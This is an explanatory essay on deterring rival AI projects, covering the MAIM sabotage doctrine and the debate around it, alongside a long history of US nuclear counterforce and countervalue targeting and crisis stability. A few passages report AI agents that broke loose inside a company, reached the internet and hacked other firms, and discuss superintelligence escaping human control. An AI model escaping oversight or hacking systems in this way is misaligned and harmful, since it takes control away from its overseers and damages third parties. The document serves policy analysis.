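# What to Hold at Risk When Deterring a Dangerous AI Project

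## What it means to hold assets at risk

In military strategy, holding an asset at risk means being able to destroy it or take it away, and making sure its owner knows this. The owner can keep the asset by refraining from some act, so the threat can succeed without being carried out. Most of the theory of such threats developed around nuclear weapons after 1945.

Strategists and AI researchers now ask how the idea applies to artificial intelligence. A government that believes a rival's AI project endangers it could threaten the project's data centers, chips, electricity supply, trained models or people. Or it could threaten something the rival values for other reasons, such as its economy, its infrastructure or the safety of its leaders. Nuclear strategists argued for decades over a similar choice between targeting an enemy's weapons (counterforce) and targeting its cities and industry (countervalue).

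An attack on the project might stop it, while an attack on the economy would only punish the rival for going ahead. A threat can also be too outlandish to believe, or so alarming that it provokes the war its makers hoped to avoid.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by making it less attractive. The owner of a shop that sells expensive coats, for example, wants nobody to leave without paying, so the door is the red line, the threshold that triggers a response. One possible response is a tag that bursts when a thief forces it off, staining the coat so that nobody will wear it. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Another is to prosecute shoplifters, so that a thief who gets home with a perfect coat may still end up in court. This is deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty even if the act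 succeeds.

Neither threat works without credibility, which is how likely the thief thinks it is that the owner can and will respond. A sign about cameras fails if everyone knows there are none, and so does a threat to prosecute from an owner who never calls the police. Potency is how bad the threatened consequence seems to the thief. A $20 fine for stealing a $900 coat has very little potency.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Taiwan as its military example. The United States, often with allies, tries to deter China from a large-scale attack on the island, and the start of such an attack is the red line. Washington deliberately keeps its intentions vague, but the implied threat combines military intervention with severe economic consequences. Intervention that defeated the landing would be denial, and sanctions that kept hurting China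 after it had taken the island would be punishment. The threat's credibility depends partly on ships and missiles and partly on whether Beijing thinks an American president would risk a war.

MIRI turns these terms into a checklist of seven conditions. Three concern the red line: the rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing it, and the deterring state can both monitor it and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must also have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened cost must exceed what the rival expects to gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to costs and benefits, though not necessarily perfectly. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2020), on which MIRI draws, gives a shorter list that includes the aggressor's motivation, and Mazarr warns against equating the strength of a deterrent with the local military balance. Two governments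 facing the same missiles can behave differently because one is more motivated to act.

### What an AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, one working at the edge of what the technology can do, is a large industrial operation with a fairly small research laboratory inside it. Its main parts are these:

- Chips: specialized processors that do the arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, as Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out.
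- Data centers: the buildings that house the chips, link them so that they can work on one task, and carry off the heat.
- Power: the electricity that runs the chips and the cooling, from the grid or from plant on the site.
- Model weights: the numbers that training produces. They are the finished model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.
- Algorithms: the methods and code for designing and training models, some of it written down and some of it know-how.
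- Researchers: the people who devise the algorithms and decide what to train. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper on AI and global security puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds.
- Money: the funds that pay for everything else. The same paper speaks of capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years.

"Compute" is the computing capacity that chips and data centers provide. The Hoover paper lists engineers and capital among the limits on how fast anyone can build AI, and losing a scarce resource would hurt a project. But a project could lose its assets in different ways. A data center stands in one place and takes a long time to replace, while a model's weights are a file, so destroying one copy leaves any other copies intact.

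### Why a rival's project might look dangerous

One fear is that the rival's project will succeed. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could design and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. It might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. They think the most likely route to this position is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too fast for anyone to catch up. They add that an American promise to use the system only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia.

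How justified this fear is depends largely on whether AI could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Delaney, reviewing the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it, because states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks and an attempt to disable every missile would probably leave dozens of warheads to launch in reply. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten American survival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, starting from the fact that deterrence rests on weapons surviving a first strike. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but deterrence depends on what the threatened government believes, and a leadership that sees even a modest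 chance of losing its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to act.

The size of the gap also matters. Delaney points out that there is no single threshold at which the leader wins. If China stayed nearly level with the United States throughout, it would have little to fear from arriving a week late.

The other fear is that the rival will accidentally build a system that escapes human control and harms everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk is higher during a recursion, when people would supervise very little, and they note that even the responsible country's allies would have reason for alarm. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, treat loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. A foreign government could not assume that the owner would shut the system down in time. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found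 that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system even on their own soil. One obstacle is backup power, which kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

To deter a government that is seeking dominance, a threat has to outweigh the enormous gain it expects from the project. If a government is instead heading toward an accident it doesn't want, good evidence of the danger might influence it as much as a threat would. Punishment after the fact is of little use in either case, because a state whose rival already has a superintelligence, or has lost control of one, may no longer be able to retaliate. Similarly, a RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack altogether. A government that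 makes any such threat therefore has to be ready to act before the project is finished.

Events in 2026 made both fears easier to take seriously. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who want to stop the building of superintelligence, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic had found hacking ability on the level of a nation-state in its Mythos model by March. They also describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems. Bilge explains in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026) that "critical" is the highest danger rating in the company's framework.

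Governments and the institutes that advise them have taken up the subject. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. It cautions that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, whatever course the technology takes.

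### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project first, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They present it as a dynamic that already exists and say they do not advocate attacks.

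The idea predates MAIM. As MIRI notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries that had signed a moratorium on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He was writing about enforcing a treaty, whereas MAIM in its minimal form doesn't need one.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, but the resemblance is loose. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on preemption. Under MAIM, a state acts when a rival's project looks like an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. In their view, the saboteur need not reveal itself, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project regardless of who would carry it out.

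MAIM contains a descriptive claim about how states will behave and a normative claim that they should preserve the resulting balance and make it steadier. Delaney finds that several critics have confused the two. For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the descriptive claim into three steps. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. The second is that China, given that belief, attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States, given both, backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The probability of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

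These probabilities are one analyst's judgments, and small changes in them change the product a lot. If each step were 80 percent likely, the product would be 51 percent, and at 50 percent each it would be about 13 percent. The steps also depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Still, the breakdown helps locate disagreements. A critic who thinks nuclear arsenals will stay safe rejects the first step, and one who thinks Beijing would never dare to strike American soil rejects the second.

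MIRI challenges the descriptive claim by asking why, if states will sabotage dangerous AI projects, nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls by the spring of 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. As a forecast, that is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that MAIM already exists.

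There is more disagreement about where the red line should lie. Hendrycks offers the example of the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that progress toward automated research is gradual, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and that the line is dangerously close to the outcome it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This comparison only partly supports their answer, because a gradual change in who writes the code inside a laboratory is much harder to notice than a blackout.

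Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out another weakness of MAIM. A state that halts its project loses it, and a state whose rivals wreck its project loses much the same thing, so it may as well try to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races anyway must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and that it reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Threats could therefore be useful without being decisive. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, and concludes that a potent enough threat would probably have to target assets beyond the AI project. Threatening those assets would shift the strategy from denial toward punishment and increase the danger of escalation.

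Hendrycks and Khoja want to replace a free-for-all of sabotage with a more orderly system of agreed escalation steps, inspections, talks about red lines, and restraint in hardening projects against attack. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's center, has published a statement urging policymakers to carry out the strategy.

Someone can accept that states may behave this way and still prefer a different arrangement. Barnett and Scher describe a similar standoff, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think it stays stable only while states can see into and disrupt each other's projects, both of which are easier when training needs many thousands of chips. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as middling. For lightly regulated private development, they rate the risk of war as middling and the risk of losing control as high. They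 would prefer an international agreement to halt development. Delaney leaves the choice open because it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

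## Counterforce and countervalue targeting in nuclear strategy

The nuclear debate over counterforce and countervalue was about what American bombers and missiles should be able to destroy in the Soviet Union and China.

Counterforce targeting means using strategic weapons to destroy or disable an enemy's military capabilities. Typical targets are missile silos, bomber bases, missile submarines, air defenses, command centers and stores of nuclear warheads. Some writers use "counterforce" only for attacks on nuclear forces and the command system behind them. Countervalue targeting means destroying or disabling an enemy's population centers, industries, resources or institutions. The *Oxford English Dictionary* calls "countervalue" a euphemism for attacking cities.

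### What each was meant to achieve

A counterforce strike has to destroy the enemy's weapons before they are launched. Destroying all of them would disarm the enemy, and destroying only some would limit the damage the attacker later suffered. In a December 1964 memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson that American missiles would limit damage best if the Soviets held off attacking American cities for an hour or more, and that bombers would help only if the Soviets waited eight hours. Counterforce therefore works best for the side that strikes first, or against an enemy that holds some of its weapons in reserve.

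A countervalue threat targets what an enemy values, such as its cities, rather than its weapons. It is meant to make aggression pointless, because the aggressor would lose more at home than it could win abroad. The threat requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack, but they do not need to be very accurate, since cities are large and do not move. The economist Thomas Schelling compared threatened cities to hostages. They give the threatening side leverage only while they are standing, so a government that destroys them at the start of a war has little left to bargain with.

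Counterforce targeting is closer to deterrence by denial, and countervalue targeting is closer to deterrence by punishment. The match is imperfect because losing an army also punishes rulers who depend on it.

### The first war plan

The first unified American plan for nuclear war combined counterforce and countervalue targeting. Before 1960, separate commands planned their own attacks and often chose the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) merged these plans, and its first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

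*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961) is a briefing on the U.S. nuclear war plan given to President Kennedy in September 1961. An earlier study had compared three target lists: military sites alone, cities and industry alone, and an "optimum mix" of both. It found shortcomings in the first two, and President Eisenhower approved the mix. Planners then cut a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. Because one weapon could destroy several neighboring installations, they needed only 1,060 aim points. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States could send 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

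About four-fifths of the aim points in SIOP-62 were military. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that he could order the forces to avoid direct attacks on cities, but they advised against it. They had designed the plan to run as a whole, and leaving out part of it would weaken the rest. They also doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on military targets from an all-out one, since so many bases lay near cities and the fallout would spread. They concluded that limiting the attack in this way had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure." According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), planners expected the plan, despite its mostly military targets, to kill another 104 million people in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

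### McNamara's offer to spare cities

McNamara wanted the president to have alternatives. He described one to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 and made it public a month later in a commencement address at the University of Michigan. McNamara (1962), in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, said that the main objective in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, which would give Moscow a strong incentive to spare American cities. He proposed to postpone attacking cities and to use the threat of doing so to control the war.

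In the same speech he argued against small national nuclear forces aimed at cities, such as Britain's and the one France was building. He warned that a major power would be tempted to destroy such a force first if it thought the force might act alone, and that using the force against that power's cities "would be tantamount to suicide."

The war planners responded with SIOP-63, which offered five attack options, some limited to nuclear targets. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, from the National Security Archive research institute, traces these options to McNamara's search for alternatives to striking cities.

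The no-cities idea soon faded as a public doctrine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) describes a furor in which people feared that talk of limited war would make nuclear weapons more likely to be used. A 1966 Joint Chiefs of Staff digest of McNamara's statements, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, recorded no known Soviet response to the offer. It also raised practical doubts about how the Soviets could destroy American bases without seriously damaging cities, and how Washington could tell which they were attacking.

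The Pentagon's estimates supported these doubts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) put American deaths at 75 million if the Soviets struck both military and urban targets, and at 56 million if they struck only military targets with weapons that exploded at ground level. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) cites corresponding estimates of 70 million and 55 million Soviet deaths. On these figures, sparing cities would have saved between a fifth and a quarter of the people who would otherwise have died, but a government that had just lost 56 million people might not have recognized the attack as restrained.

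### Assured destruction

By the end of 1964 McNamara was dividing nuclear strategy into two jobs. Assured destruction was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" even after a well-executed surprise attack. Damage limitation was the ability to weaken an enemy attack and protect the American population from it. He assigned some of the missiles, submarines and bombers to assured destruction and the rest, along with air defenses and fallout shelters, to damage limitation.

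McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough to deter. In a 1964 memorandum, he called it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population, some 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of the country's industrial capacity would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation."

The numbers later changed. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's documentary history, gives the standard that two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, reported in 1971 as 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The National Security Archive gives another version, with 30 percent of the population, 50 percent of industry and 150 cities.

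At least part of the drop from two-thirds of industry to half may reflect a change in how industry was measured. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) explains that the previous year's figures had used an index giving extra weight to war-support industries. Those plants were close together, so a few weapons appeared to destroy a large share of industry. When McNamara's staff counted all industrial output instead, the estimated damage fell at every level of attack.

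The criteria also reflected how much damage additional weapons would do. Enthoven and Smith's office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million Soviet citizens, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise those shares to only 21 and 72 percent, and returns fell further after that. This gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more missiles, but it offered little evidence of how much damage Soviet leaders could tolerate, on which deterrence depended.

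In a 1964 review obtained by the National Security Archive, the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, found that killing 30 percent of all Chinese, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" effort because 84 percent of the population was rural. After the 30 largest cities, each additional weapon would achieve much less. The staff therefore adjusted its definition of a destroyed society to fit what the weapons could do. It suggested that destroying 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and half of industrial floor space would end China as a viable nation.

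### What the war plans targeted

American war plans consistently put military targets first, even in the late 1960s, when public statements alone might have suggested that the missiles were aimed mainly at Soviet cities. The 1964 review gave top priority to destroying the enemy's military capabilities and called urban and industrial targets a "secondary concern." Planners wanted a 95 percent chance of severe damage to the most important nuclear targets and a 90 percent chance for most others.

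They sorted targets into three tasks. By Nixon's first term, as Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, explains, Alpha covered nuclear forces outside urban areas, together with the highest military and political control centers. Bravo covered other military forces outside urban areas. Charlie covered nuclear forces inside urban areas and 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector. The president could choose among five combinations, and Burr gives approximate numbers for 1971:

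| Type of strike | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | Alpha, Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Including Charlie, the target group made up of cities and factories, in a preemptive strike added 4,300 installations but required only 700 more weapons. Most of the arsenal existed to attack military targets.

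Declared policy and war plans diverged partly because they served different purposes. McNamara used assured destruction to help decide how many weapons to buy, while the SIOP specified where crews would send them. He later told his biographer that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack in a crisis, but conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives."

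The heavy investment in counterforce gave the United States little protection. A government review completed in January 1972 concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and so could not significantly limit damage to the United States and its allies. They could still damage 70 percent of the targets that supported the Soviet and Chinese war economies.

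### Schlesinger's limited options

A week after taking office in January 1969, Richard Nixon received his first SIOP briefing. It startled him and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. The plan's smallest option aimed about 1,750 weapons at Soviet nuclear forces, and neither man could imagine using it in a crisis over Berlin or the Middle East. The threat was immensely powerful but not very credible as a response to anything short of a full-scale attack on the United States.

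Kissinger pressed the Pentagon for smaller nuclear options, and in January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which ordered them. The press named the policy after James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, who had already described it to reporters. In his annual report that March, Schlesinger argued that the president needed choices "other than suicide or surrender." *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reprints the report.

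Schlesinger's guidance to the military in April called for major, selected, regional and limited options. A limited strike might use a few weapons to show that the United States was serious while leaving most of what the enemy valued intact. The guidance described the limited options only in general terms, perhaps because planners found it hard to devise plausible ones. General John Meyer, who commanded the bomber and missile force, had doubted in 1973 that the Soviets would regard any attack of more than a few missiles as limited.

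The large attacks remained in case escalation got out of control, but their purpose changed. They would now strike the Soviet Union's military, economic and political structures to keep it from quickly returning to major-power status. A White House memorandum in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series contrasts this aim with the earlier "wholesale destruction" of forces, people and industry. Schlesinger's guidance set a goal of moderate damage to about 70 percent of the war-supporting economy.

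This was partly meant to threaten decision-makers. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the study behind the directive, describes such targeting as "a more direct coercive threat to the main power blocs" in the Soviet Union and China. But Burr points out that Kissinger never explained how destroying a country's economic and political structures would differ from destroying its people. Planners also had to work out which assets a shattered economy would need most to rebuild. The Pentagon began a study to identify them. By the end of the decade, the Carter administration had given recovery targets a lower priority.

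### The countervailing strategy

In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which set out the approach his defense secretary, Harold Brown, had publicly named the "countervailing strategy" in January 1979. The directive, which the Office of the Historian published as *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, requires forces that would leave an adversary no plausible outcome it could regard as victory. The adversary should expect both to miss its war aims (denial) and to suffer losses greater than its gains (punishment).

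Brown and his colleagues reasoned that Soviet leaders might care more about their armed forces and their hold on power than about their citizens' lives. Carter therefore ordered planners to be able to aim most of a first response at military and control targets, which included nuclear forces, military command and communications, other armed forces, and factories that directly supported military operations. Planners also had to prepare separate attacks on the political control system and on general industry. The president could order these attacks at once or withhold them for a long time. A secure reserve force would keep a wider set of urban and industrial targets under threat.

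The word "countervalue" usually implies that a government values its cities most. If its leaders care more about their army and secret police, an attack on those threatens what they value, even though a planner would classify it as counterforce. American officials had to use Soviet behavior and doctrine to infer what the Politburo valued, and a mistake would have weakened the deterrent without anyone in Washington noticing.

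### Guidance since the Cold War

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank that specializes in nuclear strategy, argues that the framework of 1973 and 1974 has guided every administration since. Ronald Reagan extended the framework with a directive in 1981, and public guidance from the past two decades is broadly consistent with the institute's claim.

In June 2013 the Obama administration told Congress that its new guidance required significant counterforce capabilities and did not rely on a countervalue strategy or on minimum deterrence, which means keeping just enough surviving weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in reply. Planners were to follow the law of armed conflict and not intentionally target civilians. The Defense Department kept these positions in its November 2024 report, which referred to holding at risk "what adversaries value most." In practice this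 suggests targeting leaders, their command structures, their forces and the infrastructure that supports a war. Critics answer that many of these targets are in large cities, so the policy still threatens those cities. The current war plans are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the guidance the way historians have for the 1960s.

### Targets between the two categories

By 1980 planners were regularly using three categories that lie somewhere between missile silos and cities:

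- Leadership: the people who govern a country and command its forces, with the bunkers and communications they rely on.
- War-supporting industry: the plants that supply armed forces, such as munitions works and fuel refineries.
- Economic recovery: whatever a country would need most in order to rebuild after a war, including industry with no direct military use.

Even with these extra categories, some targets were hard to classify. An air base beside a city is a military target, but a weapon large enough to destroy it may also destroy the city. Planners in Nixon's first term classified such targets by location, putting nuclear bases in open country under Alpha and those in urban areas under Charlie, alongside factories. A president who spared the cities would therefore have left some of the enemy's nuclear weapons untouched.

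Whether an arms factory counted as a military target depended on the guidance in force. Military guidance in the 1960s grouped war-supporting industry with urban and industrial resources, whereas PD-59 counted a factory as a military target if it gave immediate support to operations. The length of a war matters because destroying a tank plant hardly affects a war that ends in a day but could decide one that lasts for months. Carter wanted forces able to fight a long war.

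A power grid can be both a counterforce and a countervalue target because it serves the military and civilians. In the early 1950s, planners ranked power plants below the bases from which Soviet aircraft could deliver atomic bombs, in the same group as refineries and shipyards. The same lines may feed a radar station, a munitions works and a million apartments. If the radar station has its own generators, it will keep running after the apartments go dark, and an attack justified on military grounds will mostly hurt civilians. So even when the armed forces draw power from a grid, attacking it may do little to weaken them.

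U.S. planners reclassified leadership bunkers more than any other target. SIOP-62 grouped major government control centers with nuclear forces. The 1964 guidance gave priority only to local control centers outside big cities, but by the late 1960s Alpha included a package of strikes on the top leadership in Moscow and Beijing. Schlesinger's guidance placed leaders among the targets critical to recovery, and PD-59 separated military command from political control. Destroying a bunker might prevent a launch order, and threatening to destroy it might frighten a ruler who would sacrifice a city. But a war is hard to end if nobody left has the authority to end it. In 1968, State Department officials suggested leaving Moscow and Beijing alone so that the United States would "have someone to talk to."

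## How the choice of nuclear targets affects stability

Weapons aimed at an enemy's missiles might limit the damage of a nuclear war, but they might also make one more likely. In the late 1950s, several strategists who worked at or with RAND began to study how each side's forces would affect the other in a crisis, before anyone had fired. They were interested in crisis stability, which exists when neither side gains by striking first. Later RAND work treated a closely related idea as the probability that nobody launches a large nuclear first strike over a period such as the next 100 years.

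Nuclear strategists concluded that stability depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government that is sure its weapons would survive can wait before using them, and an enemy that is also sure they would survive has little reason to attack.

### The argument against counterforce

The argument that counterforce is destabilizing has five premises:

1. A nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one.
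2. Counterforce weapons can destroy a large part of a poorly protected force before it is in use.
3. When they can, each side would do better in a war by striking first than by striking second.
4. Both sides know this, so each must worry that the other will attack out of fear.
5. Warnings are unreliable and leave little time, so fear can cause a war that neither side wanted.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common belief that a few hydrogen bombs on each side had made war impossible. A journalist had written that ten American bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even at ten separate bases, in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Survival was also only one of six hurdles. The force had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime.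 After an attack, someone had to order the retaliation and get the order through, and the bombers or missiles had to reach enemy territory, get past its defenses and destroy targets that might be in shelters.

Buying more weapons did not necessarily help. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing about $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker's cost advantage was at least ten to one, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

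Some weapons were useful only to the side that fired first. The United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. The missiles were slow to fuel and apparently lacked strong shelters, so they would probably not survive to retaliate, but they could do great harm in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter warned that Moscow might therefore see them as a sign that Washington meant to strike first. He wrote that if both sides' forces were this vulnerable, the situation would resemble a gun duel in a Western, and waiting would be extraordinarily risky.

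He was too pessimistic about the early 1960s, because the Soviet Union built very few intercontinental missiles before 1962. But his distinction between the weapons a country owns and those that would survive an attack became the basis of most later thinking about stability.

### Reciprocal fear

Schelling explained how two governments that both prefer peace might still fight, first in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then at greater length in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may fire in self-defense if they think the other is about to shoot, or think the other expects them to shoot.

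His model gives peace a value of 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack a value of 0. A side that achieves surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Suppose there is also a probability *P* that the other side will attack when it shouldn't, because of an accident, a misjudgment or plain irrationality. The two choices are then worth:

- Holding back: (1 − *P*) − *Ph*
- Attacking: (1 − *P*)*h*

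Holding back is better only if *P* is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so peace holds until one side thinks it has an even chance of being attacked. If better counterforce weapons raised *h* to 0.9, a one-in-ten chance would be enough to make attacking the better choice.

In this version of the model, two calculating players who both know *P* either hold back or attack at once. Schelling had expected fear to build up gradually, as each side worried about the other's worry, and it does once he adds a warning system that can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to launch because of a seagull, which gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

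A country can therefore benefit from making its enemy's weapons safer from attack. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. For the same reason, he thought Americans should search hard for ways to detect missile submarines while hoping that no such ways existed. He called a weapon that could kill people but could not damage the other side's striking force "profoundly defensive," because its owner had no reason to use it first.

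The political scientist Robert Jervis later connected this fear to arms races. A state that buys weapons for its own safety often makes its neighbors less safe, and the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Missiles in silos, for example, can retaliate against cities or destroy other silos, so an American government that bought more of them as insurance would have looked to Moscow much like one planning to attack. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were less alarming. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not help find the other side's submarines, so each country could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

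### How extra warheads reward the first strike

A simplified example shows how much the design of the weapons matters. Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos and no other nuclear weapons. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. The chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the chance of destroying the silo is 0.91.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
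|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos it can aim at | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missiles it destroys | about 455 | about 910 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |
| Missiles the victim has left | about 545 | about 90 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole arsenal and faces an enemy with 545 missiles. Judged by missile count alone, each government is better off being attacked than attacking, so a leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal can wait for better evidence.

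With ten warheads per missile, the country that strikes first ends up with 800 missiles and the other with 90. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway therefore has a strong reason to start it. The attacker also keeps 8,000 warheads, with which it can threaten the victim's cities if the victim retaliates. This incentive to strike first can arise without either country becoming more aggressive.

The number of silos destroyed per missile fired is the number of warheads on the missile, divided by two and multiplied by 0.91. This is greater than one if the missile carries three or more warheads. A single-warhead missile can't destroy more than one silo, however accurate it is, so a force of such missiles can't gain a numerical advantage by attacking a force of equal size.

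The example exaggerates the temptation to strike first, because the victim's 90 remaining missiles carry 900 warheads, which could destroy the attacker's cities. Striking first looks attractive only to a government that expects a war whatever it does, or that believes its victim would be too frightened to retaliate. Real arsenals also include submarines and bombers. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived, which would save the missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous.

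Schelling used similar arithmetic to show that cutting arsenals can make them less safe. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400.

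### The case for counterforce

Threatening cities also has a serious weakness, because the threat can be hard to believe when the enemy can retaliate in kind. If the Soviet army had overrun West Germany without attacking the United States, Washington could have destroyed Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then have destroyed American ones. Wohlstetter noted in 1958 that Europeans had begun to doubt whether Americans would sacrifice their own cities for Europe.

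Colin Gray, then at the Hudson Institute, warned in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979) that if deterrence failed, a president would have to choose between surrendering and carrying on without a clear strategy. Gray and Payne developed this view in *Victory Is Possible* (1980), arguing that a nuclear war could have a wide range of outcomes, and that officials who assumed nobody could survive one were planning so badly that they risked making that assumption true.

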